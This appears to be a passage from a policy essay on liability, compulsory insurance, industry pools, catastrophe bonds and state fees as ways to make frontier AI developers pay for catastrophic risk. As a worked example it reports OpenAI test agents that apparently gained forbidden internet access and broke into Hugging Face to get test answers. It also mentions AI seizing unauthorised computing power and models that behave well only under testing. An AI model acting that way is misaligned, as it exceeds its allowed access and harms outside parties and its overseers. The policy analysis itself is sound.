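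Now suppose the claimant's expert puts the chances at 20% and 4%. Each estimate is ten times higher, so the expected loss is a hundred times higher, at $8 billion. Experts disagree this widely about AI.

Weil answers that juries already set dollar amounts for pain and suffering after hearing from opposing experts. He thinks they needn't be accurate in each case as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. This holds only while the awards stay well below what the developer can afford. Suppose the correct award is $4 billion and the jury is equally likely to choose $1 billion or $7 billion. A developer with $5 billion will pay either $1 billion or $5 billion, which averages $3 billion. Federal judges can also cut an excessive award but generally can't raise one that is too low. Both effects reduce the expected payment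 even if juries are unbiased.

Trout thinks that courts' estimates would be ad hoc and highly variable, and that developers would learn little from the threat of such awards about which precautions to take. He suggests that a developer might decide good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. Lawyers can be the better investment because a developer pays for safety before every release but needs lawyers only after an accident. In the running example, a $50 million defense that halves the award costs the developer an average of $5 million and saves it an average of $40 million. Trout would have the government charge developers in advance for the uninsurable risk of each training run, at a price based on a survey of experts. The experts would have to estimate the same small probabilities as the courts, but developers would know the price before they started training.

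Weil also argues that regulators must estimate the risk too, and must do so earlier and with less information than a jury, which after a near miss has seen how the system failed. The jury does have more evidence, but Weil's own rule against hindsight weakens his argument by limiting how jurors can use that evidence. *N* is the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or released the system, using what it knew or should have known. The accident may help evaluators choose which scenarios to examine, but they shouldn't raise their probability estimates because it happened. Jurors who have just heard about the victims may find this rule hard to follow.

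A regulator can also often manage without a precise estimate of the uninsurable risk, while a jury applying the formula needs one. If a $5 million monitoring system would halve that risk, it is worth requiring whenever the risk exceeds $10 million, whether the actual figure is $80 million or $8 billion.

### Applying the formula to a real incident

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under Weil's rules and established liability, the court would have some of the facts it needed. Hugging Face could document its own losses, *Cₚ*, with its bills for investigators and rebuilt machines. The elasticity would also favor Hugging Face, because tighter isolation and better monitoring would probably also make a more dangerous escape less likely.

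The court would then have to decide which conduct was wrongful. Weil writes about training or deploying a system, while the break-in happened during an internal test. If the wrong was restarting the hacking tests on July 7, *N* covers only what might have gone wrong in those tests. If the wrong was training the models, *N* includes everything they might have done later, and is probably much larger. *Cₜ* also changes, because it must include the expected losses of every other company the agents might have attacked.

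It would also need a boundary between insurable and uninsurable harm. Weil told AXRP that liability policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. He would set the boundary low at first and raise it for a developer that could show it had more cover. If the boundary were $10 billion, a runaway agent that did $5 billion of damage would add to *Cₜ*, and only a disaster above the boundary would add to *N*.

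OpenAI would argue that *N* was close to zero because its agents' only goal was to get the answers to a test. Weil accepts that a system with narrow goals may pose little catastrophic risk. But he would ask whether the developer could have been confident of this beforehand, and he doubts that developers usually can. To settle the question, independent evaluators would need to test both models as they were in July, including the unreleased research model, so the court would have to order OpenAI to preserve them.

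Even then, the award would depend mostly on one disputed number. Suppose, for illustration, that Hugging Face lost $5 million, that the tests had an expected compensable harm of $10 million, and that the elasticities were equal. The award would then be half of *N*. An expert who thought the tests carried a one-in-a-million chance of a $20 trillion disaster would recommend $10 million. Another who put the chance at one in 10,000 would recommend $1 billion. The jury could not tell from what happened at Hugging Face which expert was right.

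## Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A jury applying Weil's formula has to estimate the risk of a catastrophe once a smaller accident has already happened. An insurer has to estimate that risk in advance, and loses money if its estimate is too low. A law that requires developers to buy liability insurance therefore makes them pay for the risk before anyone is hurt, while they can still afford to.

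### What a premium changes

Without insurance, the developer with $5 billion won't spend $50 million on a safeguard against a $10 billion disaster. If the law required it to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million without the safeguard and $40 million with it. These premiums equal the claims the insurer expects to pay, ignoring its own costs and profits.

| Expected cost to the firm | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Cheaper choice |
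|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50 million | 50 + 20 = $70 million | Do not buy |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer can see the safeguard | $100 million | 50 + 40 = $90 million | Buy |
| Compulsory insurance, insurer cannot see it | $100 million | 50 + 100 = $150 million | Do not buy |

If the insurer can check for the safeguard, the firm will spend $50 million on it to save $60 million in premiums. The law has to require the policy because going without insurance costs the firm only $50 million.

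A premium can also correct for overconfidence. If managers underestimate the risk, an insurer with a better estimate will still offer them a $60 million discount, and they gain by taking it even if they think the insurer overestimates the danger.

Compulsory insurance also changes the decision to release a model. Without insurance, the firm goes ahead with the harmful release, which would earn $75 million. If the firm must be fully insured, that release would cost it $90 million with the safeguard or $100 million without it, so the firm abandons the release.

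### When the insurer cannot see the safeguard

In the table's last row, the premium is the same whatever the firm does, so the firm leaves out the safeguard. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. The insurer expects it and charges $100 million. The chance of disaster stays at 1%, though the victims would be fully compensated.

Both companies would do better if the insurer could inspect. The safeguard and the remaining risk together cost $90 million, while the risk without the safeguard costs $100 million, so a reliable inspection is worth paying for if it costs less than $10 million.

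Insurers also limit moral hazard with deductibles, which leave the first part of any loss with the policyholder. A deductible isn't enough here, because even if it put the firm's whole $5 billion at risk, installing the safeguard would save the firm only $30 million. To make the safeguard worthwhile for the firm, the insurer would still have to discount the rest of the cover by at least $20 million, which it will do only if it can tell that the safeguard is installed.

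A premium that ignores safeguards can still discourage dangerous activity. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even crude premiums, based on things like a company's size and how widely it deploys its models, would slow the industry's race. In the example, a flat $100 million premium would stop the $75 million release, but it would also stop some beneficial releases. A release that earns $95 million would leave society $5 million better off if the firm installed the safeguard, but the firm would lose money after paying the premium.

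### How the Price-Anderson Act divides the bill

The United States has required civilian nuclear operators to insure against catastrophe since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. At the time, private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, so the government added $500 million. Congress later phased out the government's share for large commercial reactors and made the industry pay instead. The current system has two layers of funding and a cap on liability.

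| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million per site |
| Contributions after an accident | Operators of all large commercial reactors, whether or not they were at fault | Up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly installments of about $25 million |
| Above the cap of roughly $16 billion | Nobody has a legal duty to pay | Congress has promised to consider further compensation |

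Under the Act, the operator's insurance pays for an accident even if the reactor's manufacturer was to blame. Victims don't have to work out which company to pursue, and insurers don't have to set money aside for several policies on the same accident. State law still decides who is liable. But if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the companies give up most of their defenses, including that they were careful, which in practice makes them strictly liable. The commission decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify. Insurers paid about $70 million in claims and legal costs after that accident, and operators have never had to contribute to the second layer.

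Only the first layer gives an operator a discount for being safe. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that sells this cover, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. In the second layer, each operator owes the same amount per reactor however safe its plant is, and pays nothing until an accident happens.

Other countries also combine private and public money. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention on nuclear liability provides for at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from member states together.

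Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examine. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is more cautious. It points out that Price-Anderson covers roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under a single regulator, and that an accident at one plant causes a localized loss. A defect in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This difference matters less if the law covers only the few companies that train frontier models, which a regulator can easily identify. It would still be harder to show that a model caused scattered losses than that a reactor had leaked.

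### Trout's proposal for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes applying the nuclear model to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Lawmakers might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The developer would be strictly liable for these events, and nobody else would be liable. The law would cap what the developer owes and make it buy insurance.

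He gives several reasons besides developers' limited assets for making insurance compulsory. The developers that move fastest are probably the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium replaces their estimate of the risk with an insurer's. If insurance were voluntary, the riskiest firms might be the most eager to buy it, which would raise the price for everyone. Requiring all frontier developers to buy it avoids this problem.

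Trout also expects insurers of catastrophic risk to do more to prevent accidents than insurers usually do. They have to study how a disaster might happen, because accidents are too rare and too expensive for them to wait for statistics. They would also probably have to pool their money to offer enough cover. An insurer normally hesitates to pay for safety research that helps its competitors' customers, but a single pool would have less reason to hesitate because it would have no competitors.

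Trout wrote this proposal as an independent researcher. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance and would probably gain if governments made developers buy it. He says he finished the research for his later work on insurance before joining, and that the company did not fund it.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson call its cap a subsidy, because operators don't pay to insure harm above roughly $16 billion and the public bears that risk without compensation. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at less than 1% of the cost of power from a new reactor, but any such estimate depends on the assumed likelihood of a very large accident. A similar cap for AI could be a much larger subsidy, because the largest losses might account for most of the expected harm.

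Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps liability, so a cap well above what a developer could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, makes the developer responsible for more harm than before. He adds that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that AI's benefits to the rest of society justify keeping premiums affordable.

His reply works for a developer with few assets. The safeguard is worth only $30 million to the uninsured developer with $5 billion, even if the disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage. If the law capped liability at $200 billion and required the developer to insure all of it, the safeguard would cut the developer's premium by $1.2 billion, so the developer would be willing to pay up to 40 times as much for it.

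The same policy can weaken the incentive for a rich developer. With a $200 billion cap, the developer whose owners have $300 billion at stake would pay up to $1.2 billion for the safeguard, instead of $1.8 billion without a cap. With a $16 billion cap like the nuclear industry's, it would pay up to $96 million. Trout would reject such a low cap, because he wants the cap set well above what developers could pay. For the technology giants, that means hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the $20 billion or so that he thinks insurers could cover.

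A legislature could avoid this problem by requiring insurance without capping liability. The insurer would pay up to the policy's limit, and the developer would remain liable for everything above it. The developer still couldn't pay for losses beyond its assets, but a rich developer would have to pay for losses above the policy's limit.

Trout also argues that raising the cap far above $200 billion would only make developers scale back their work, not take more care. That may be true if they run out of useful precautions, but some precautions, such as a long delay, may cost several billion dollars, and a higher cap could give developers a reason to take them. Scaling back is also the right response when a release would cause more expected harm than good.

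### When insurers reduce harm and when they increase it

Insurance always weakens the policyholder's reason to be careful, so it reduces harm only if the insurer more than makes up for this. In December 2025 Trout set out a two-step test for when that happens. He first asks whether the industry was taking too little care without insurance, since otherwise an insurer has nothing to correct. He then asks whether the insurer has both the means and the motive to make its customers safer.

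Car insurance shows that insurance can either reduce risk or increase it. American insurers paid for a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Another study found strong evidence of moral hazard as more drivers took out insurance.

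The pattern is similar for pollution. Trout reports that insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms more careless, whereas insurance against large accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. He attributes the difference partly to policy size. People he spoke to in the industry said that insurers give a customer far more attention once its policy exceeds about $100 million.

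Insurers can also reduce their payouts without making anyone safer. After a hack, some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This makes the company less likely to lose in court, but it learns less about preventing the next attack. Insurers that cover discrimination claims have mainly taught employers to avoid lawsuits rather than treat their staff fairly. Trout concludes that insurance works best with clear, strict liability, because a company that owes damages regardless of fault gains less from hiding its mistakes.

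He cites workers' compensation as a success. In the 1910s, American states made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices were also changing, so the decline was not all due to insurers.

Premiums can fail to encourage care when claims come long after the conduct that caused them. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the largest lawsuits came decades later, when insurers could no longer change their customers' behavior. Insurance against crime has a different problem, because a kidnapper may prefer a victim whose insurer will pay the ransom. Insurers in the main kidnap market have worked together to limit this effect, and Trout thinks they can do so because there are few of them.

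He also examines whether insurers can price rare disasters. They seem to handle dangers fairly well when they have thought about them beforehand, and badly otherwise. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and came through COVID-19 reasonably well, while insurers covering businesses' lost income had overlooked the risk and lost heavily. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism.

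Trout's most encouraging example comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers expected one serious incident in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000. Trout says the insurers were right to within a factor of ten or so. This is impressive, but serious accidents have been so rare that it's hard to tell a good estimate from a lucky one. He also accepts that the operator of Three Mile Island already had liability insurance when the accident happened.

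### His verdict on frontier AI

Trout thinks insurers could do a lot to make frontier AI safer, but only for large accidents that hurt outsiders. Developers already have commercial reasons to fix the small, frequent failures that annoy their customers. He doesn't expect insurers to do this on their own, and he thinks the success of any insurance requirement would depend on its details.

He thinks a bad law would make many companies buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would give each harm little attention, exclude catastrophes and learn what to charge only as claims came in. The largest companies would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and can't act as an independent check on it.

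He would instead require a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes. The policies could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from biological and other weapons. Cover from a developer's own captive insurer would not count toward the minimum. He expects that few if any insurers would offer much more than $500 million without government pressure, so developers or insurers would have to set up a dedicated institution to provide the rest.

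On its own, a $2 billion policy would not lead the developer in the running example to buy the $50 million safeguard. If the policy paid the first $2 billion of a $10 billion disaster and the developer then lost its own $5 billion, the safeguard would save the developer 0.6% of $7 billion, or $42 million. The policy would have to cover about $3.3 billion for the safeguard to save the developer as much as it costs.

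Trout therefore relies on the insurer's power to refuse coverage as well as on the price. An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that lacks a safeguard, and if the law requires insurance, that developer has to stop. The safeguard would reduce the insurer's expected claims by $12 million, and the developer would pay for it. A sole insurer could insist on it, but an insurer with competitors might lose the customer by doing so. A sole insurer could also demand precautions that cost the developer far more than they are worth to anyone.

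Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers will reward AI companies for being safer, because cyber insurers competed on price and rarely enforced strict security requirements. Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to keep up with technology that changes so fast, but points out that they can test an AI system cheaply by attacking it, which they could never do with a reactor. Such tests are more likely to detect poor security and vulnerability to misuse than to expose a model that behaves well only during testing.

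### The market in 2026

Businesses that use AI may already have some cover for the harm it causes, because their general insurance policies don't mention AI. The industry calls this silent cover. Insurers never priced it, and many are now preparing to remove it.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to add AI exclusions to their policies. According to The Information, a technology news site, state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April 2026. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint. Insurers may not use every exclusion they have obtained. AIG says it has no current plans to apply its own. In July, the company that drafts many standard American policies confirmed that it was working on exclusions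 for AI agents.

Some insurers are instead offering AI cover. Munich Re pays out if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. AIUC sells cover only to companies that pass an audit against its own safety standard, which comes close to the inspections in Trout's proposal. But the limits on these policies are far below the losses a catastrophe would cause.

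| Cover or loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance | Up to $25 million per customer |
| AIUC | Up to $50 million per customer |
| OpenAI's own cover for emerging AI risks, as reported in October 2025 | Up to $300 million |
| Minimum cover in Trout's proposal | $2 billion |
| Disaster in the running example | $10 billion |
| Cap for an American nuclear accident | About $16 billion |

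OpenAI's reported insurance policy would cover 3% of the losses from the disaster in the example. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, so even ordinary lawsuits can exceed the insurance developers can get.

Large policies would also cost much more than the fair premiums in the example. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At 6%, the $10 billion policy would cost $600 million instead of $40 million. At that price, a developer might abandon a release that society would want. The higher premium would also give the developer no extra reason to buy the safeguard unless the insurer offered a discount for it.

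### Will cover develop as cyber insurance did?

Abraham and Sharkey believe that worries about AI insurance will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Some AI liability is already covered by policies that don't mention AI, and a few insurers sell explicit cover. Cyber insurance also started small and is now worth $16.6 billion a year in the United States. Abraham and Sharkey expect AI insurance to grow in the same way, and want courts to take this into account when they decide who is liable.

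CSIS accepts that the new policies partly support this view, but notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. It fears that businesses will avoid AI in the meantime because they can't insure against its risks. AI losses could also be harder to spread. Insurers count on most customers not making a claim in the same year, but thousands of businesses now depend on the same few models, so one defect could cause losses for all of them at once.

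The CSIS paper's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, developed the idea of licensed private bodies that would verify the safety of AI systems, and the paper recommends that governments license them. The sponsorship is a reason to be cautious about the paper's claim that poor information is the most fundamental obstacle to AI insurance, because Fathom's idea is meant to solve that problem. It doesn't undermine the paper's account of the exclusions, which insurers have to file with regulators.

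The two sides mostly disagree about ordinary losses, such as those caused by a chatbot that gives a customer bad advice. Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about those. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent for catastrophes, because after more than two decades most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude the worst attacks. If AI insurance develops the same way, it could become a large and profitable business without covering the losses that developers can't pay.

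CSIS is also mainly concerned with whether businesses will adopt AI, not with whether developers will be careful. An exclusion leaves a company liable but uninsured, so a developer that could pay for the harm itself has more reason to take care. The lack of cover weakens deterrence only for losses that exceed the developer's assets, and insurers rarely covered those.

AIUC and its partners are more optimistic about large policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) predicts that companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. Its authors include Weil and staff of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though not all of them endorse every claim. Many of their employers would profit from a larger market. But according to the report, ordinary insurance is unlikely to cover the most extreme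 risks, such as biological weapons or a loss of control over AI systems.

Nobody sells AI developers $10 billion of catastrophe cover today, so a legislature that required it would effectively ban frontier development until someone offered it.

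## Sharing the loss across the industry or the state

If insurers won't sell $10 billion of cover, the money for losses that large has to come from other developers, investors or the government. Any of them could pay victims after a disaster, but an arrangement will deter a developer from taking risks only if the developer has to pay more beforehand for taking them.

### Making rivals pay the rest

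When an American insurance company fails, a state guaranty association collects money from other insurers and pays the failed company's customers, up to a limit. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a similar rule for AI. If a developer causes a disaster and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest, called the residual liability.

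Suppose four equally risky developers have $5 billion each, and one causes a $10 billion disaster. It pays $5 billion and goes bankrupt. Its three rivals cover the rest by paying about $1.67 billion each, so the victims receive everything they are owed.

The rule doesn't directly change the responsible developer's incentive, because the developer can still lose only $5 billion and the $50 million safeguard still saves it $30 million. But the safeguard now also saves each rival $10 million. If each rival contributed $7 million, the developer would pay $29 million for a safeguard that saves it $30 million, and each rival would be $3 million better off. Four companies could plausibly strike this bargain, whereas a developer could never bargain with everyone who owns a computer. Each rival would still prefer to let the other two pay, and none will offer money unless it knows the safeguard is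 missing.

### Can rivals monitor each other?

Friedman expects developers to monitor each other because they know more about AI than regulators do and can act faster. He also expects them to share tools for detecting and limiting dangerous behavior. A developer that builds such a tool earns little from it today because competitors can copy it. Under shared liability, the developer would benefit from those copies because they would reduce the damages it might have to pay for someone else's disaster.

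The nuclear industry offers some evidence that shared liability encourages companies to regulate each other. According to the blog aashishreddy, reactor operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to regulate themselves, partly because they must all contribute after a serious accident at any plant. But those operators mostly served separate regions, so they could show each other their plants without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a rival would not have known about the alerts that OpenAI's staff had seen. Shared liability would give rivals a reason to ask for such information, but it would not entitle them to receive it or to stop a dangerous test.

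### Do careful developers subsidise careless ones?

Friedman would have riskier developers pay a larger share of the loss. He suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, and compares it to how the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges banks. But none of those figures changes when a developer installs a safeguard.

The table shows what each of the four developers can expect to pay for the others' disasters if only one of them buys the safeguard.

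| | Risk it imposes on the others | Expected payment, equal shares | Expected payment, shares that track risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with the safeguard | $20 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| Each developer without it | $50 million | $40 million | $48 million |

With equal shares, the careful developer pays more than the careless ones, because it has three careless rivals and each of them has only two. If shares depend on each developer's actual risk, buying the safeguard cuts a developer's expected payment from $50 million to $25 million. It also protects $30 million of the developer's own money, so the developer saves $55 million in total and buys the safeguard. The saving shrinks as others follow, because there is less liability to share. The third developer to consider the safeguard would save only about $49 million and would not buy it. A formula that charges developers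 less if they have safeguards therefore helps a good deal, but someone has to inspect the developers to apply it.

Sharing the bill could also make the responsible developer less careful. Friedman's simplest solution is for rivals to pay nothing until the developer has run out of money, but he worries that bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety research or send the developer's staff and technology to a more reckless company. He therefore considers a lower threshold, with the rivals' payments treated as loans. If rivals instead paid everything above $2 billion and were never repaid, the safeguard would save the responsible developer only $12 million.

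A $20 billion disaster would bankrupt all four companies in the example. In practice, the pool might also shrink just when victims needed it, because investors who saw one AI company cause a disaster could abandon the others. Friedman also acknowledges that rivals have little to fear if courts rarely hold the first developer liable.

### Would antitrust law allow it?

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Friedman thinks genuine safety cooperation would probably be legal under the "rule of reason", under which courts weigh an agreement's effects on competition, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt.

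The exemption looks necessary for the more ambitious agreements. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense. Developers could probably share a monitoring tool without much legal risk, but agreeing to postpone their next models by six months would look like an agreement to restrict supply. A long delay is also the precaution a developer is least likely to take alone.

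### Industry mutuals

Developers could instead set up a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its policyholders own. Each developer would pay premiums based on its own risk, and the mutual would return any surplus to its members. Trout prefers this to an ordinary insurer because members keep the savings from safety research, can lend the mutual their engineers, and may tell it things they would hide from an outsider. Most of the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* points out that many of the largest American law firms insure each other this way, even though they compete and could buy commercial policies.

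In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) argues that a mutual for AI would enforce standards, pool safety research and have members review each other's incidents. Like Trout, he works for AIUC.

A mutual improves on Friedman's rule because it can inspect a developer before covering it and lower the developer's premium for installing a safeguard. Trout adds that the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law. The exemption doesn't protect boycotts, so a mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude a competing developer. This limit matters most if insurance is compulsory, because a developer without cover would then have to stop work. The mutual would need published safety standards so that it could refuse a dangerous developer without appearing to shut out a rival.

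Members might also agree to keep the standards low. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry. Trout warns that this gives a monopoly insurer less reason to fund research that would raise the standard for everyone. Under strict liability, the insurer gains from anything that prevents harm.

The mutual then has to raise the money. If each of the four developers had the safeguard and made one release a year, their fair premiums would total $160 million a year. At that rate, saving $10 billion would take more than 60 years. Members would have to put in billions at the start or promise to pay more after a disaster, when they could pay only what they still had. Trout and colleagues don't expect traditional insurers to supply most of the capital. If developers won't form a mutual, Trout proposes that the government threaten to make insurers provide the cover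 jointly, at higher premiums.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have more money than the insurance industry. A catastrophe bond pays them a high return, but they can lose their investment if a particular disaster happens. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

Daniel Reti and Weil proposed catastrophe bonds for AI in AI Frontiers. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly return, called the coupon. If a defined event, called the trigger, occurred, some or all of the money would go toward paying for the damage. Otherwise, investors would get it back when the bond ended.

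The trigger could be a court award, which is accurate but may take years. An event such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of more than a set amount of computing power would be easier to measure, but it might cause little damage, and a disaster might happen without it. A third option is a threshold for total AI losses across the industry, which avoids disputes over who was responsible but weakens each developer's incentive to prevent harm. Reti and Weil suggest combining the first two, so that a measured event would move the money into escrow and a court would release it after establishing liability.

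They expect hedge funds and specialist catastrophe investors to buy the bonds. These investors like hurricane bonds because a hurricane rarely moves the stock market. An AI disaster probably would, so buyers could lose money on the bond and on their technology shares at the same time. Some might hedge by betting against AI companies.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average and demand a coupon of 10% to 14%. At those rates, five developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Part of each developer's coupon would depend on an independent index of its safety.

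High coupons could strengthen the incentive to take care. Suppose the developer in the running example could sell a $5 billion bond to cover the half of the disaster it can't pay for. The formula sets the coupon at five to seven times the expected loss, so the safeguard would cut the coupon by $150 million to $210 million. The developer would then buy the safeguard for $50 million. But it might also spend $150 million on precautions that prevent only $60 million of harm.

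The existing market gives little reason to expect a bond that large. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, partly because investors must put up the full amount in advance. They add that the risk is still expensive to assess and that developers know far more about it than investors do. In September, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) reported that nobody had yet issued a cyber catastrophe bond that year in the main market for large institutions. But the fund manager Man Group thinks existing cyber bonds can withstand the disruption from Claude Mythos, according to *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026).

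### Charging a fee for each training run

A government can raise more than any of these pools, but public money offered too cheaply makes companies careless. Trout cites the American oil spill fund, which mainly collects a fixed tax on each barrel, however carefully a company handles its oil. After September 11, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, and Trout and colleagues describe that program as a straight subsidy that seems to have reduced care. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes federal reinsurance for losses beyond what private insurance and an industry pool would cover. That plan raises the same problem unless the government charges for the reinsurance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also questions whether taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good.

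Trout would therefore make developers pay in advance. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join a government program and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for disasters. An agency would estimate the damage from each possible disaster, and surveyed experts would estimate its probability. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the federal government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for severe AI risks.

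In the running example, the fee would equal the fair insurance premium, so the developer would buy the safeguard if the survey accounted for it. Trout's sample question is only about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based on that answer would discourage large training runs but wouldn't reward safeguards. He similarly criticizes the government's old fees for nuclear operators, which depended only on a reactor's power output.

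He would spend part of the revenue on safety research, using a matching formula called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of developers' contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. The formula favors research that several developers find useful, though one developer could cheat by splitting its contribution among several front companies.

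### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

Nobody can check an estimate of a rare disaster by waiting to see whether it happens. Trout would instead pay experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

1. Each expert answers a question, such as whether the chance of a particular disaster is high or low.
2. Each expert also predicts what share of the other experts will give each answer.
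3. Each answer earns a score of *log(actual share / average predicted share)*. The score is positive if the answer is more common than the experts predicted.
4. Experts earn a further reward for accurate predictions, so they have no reason to distort them.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose everyone knows that 60% of experts will privately judge the risk high if a model is dangerous, but only 20% will if it is safe. Before anyone judges the model, the two possibilities seem equally likely. An expert who judges the risk high thinks there is a 75% chance that the model is dangerous, and predicts that half of the experts will say "high". An expert who judges the risk low predicts that a third will say "high".

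The average prediction therefore lies between 33% and 50%. If the model is dangerous, 60% of experts say "high", which is more than predicted. If it is safe, only 20% do, which is less than predicted. An expert who believes the model is probably dangerous therefore expects "high" to be more common than predicted and expects to earn more by saying it. The table gives the average scores, assuming everyone else is honest.

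| | Says "high" | Says "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who thinks the risk is high | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| Expert who thinks the risk is low | −0.28 | +0.05 |

Both do better by being honest. A developer could also say it thinks a risk is high without disclosing the secret test results behind that opinion.

### When the experts work for the developers

Answering honestly may raise a developer's fee. If the government paid $1 million per point, a developer that thought the risk was high would earn about $300,000 more by admitting it. But if lying reduced a $100 million fee by 1%, the developer would save $1 million. Trout suggests paying much larger rewards, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second option, a developer could still gain by exaggerating the risk of its rivals' models.

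An expert also does best by being honest only if they expect most others to be honest. If everyone says "low" and predicts that everyone else will, the answer is exactly as common as predicted and scores zero. The government couldn't tell from the scores whether the experts really agreed or had colluded. Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and make sure that the vast majority of respondents were independent. Finding enough independent respondents may be difficult, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the developers, own their shares or hope to be hired by them.

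The method is weakest when only a few people know about a danger, yet that is the kind of private information Trout wants the survey to collect. A member of the OpenAI team that noticed its agents' forbidden internet access in May 2026 would have known that most outside experts had no such evidence, so he couldn't have taken his own worry as a sign that others were worried. He would have expected "high" to be an unpopular answer and might have earned more by saying "low".

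Experts must also predict the answers from their own knowledge, so Trout would ban participants from polling their colleagues just before the survey. But researchers have already published large surveys of AI experts, and respondents would learn even more about what others think from yearly government surveys. The method rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so it can't correct a mistake that most experts share. Trout says that the available studies support the theory but that it needs more testing.

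### Payment before and after a loss

The designs differ most for disasters that would cost far more than anyone could pay. For example, the earlier release has a 1-in-12,500 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $80 million.

| Design | When the money is due | Expected cost or charge for this risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability, three rivals with $5 billion each | After the disaster | $1.2 million |
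| Mutual with $10 billion of cover | Before, as a premium | $0.8 million |
| $500 million catastrophe bond | Before, as a coupon | $0.2 million to $0.3 million |
| State fee based on the full loss | Before training | $80 million |

The mutual and the bond both raise money in advance, but only for losses they might have to cover. Neither arrangement gives a reason to charge for extinction, since no one would be left to claim a payout. The state couldn't pay for extinction either, as Trout acknowledges, but it can still charge developers for the risk. The fee works as a tax on that risk, which developers pay before a catastrophe can bankrupt them or destroy the government.

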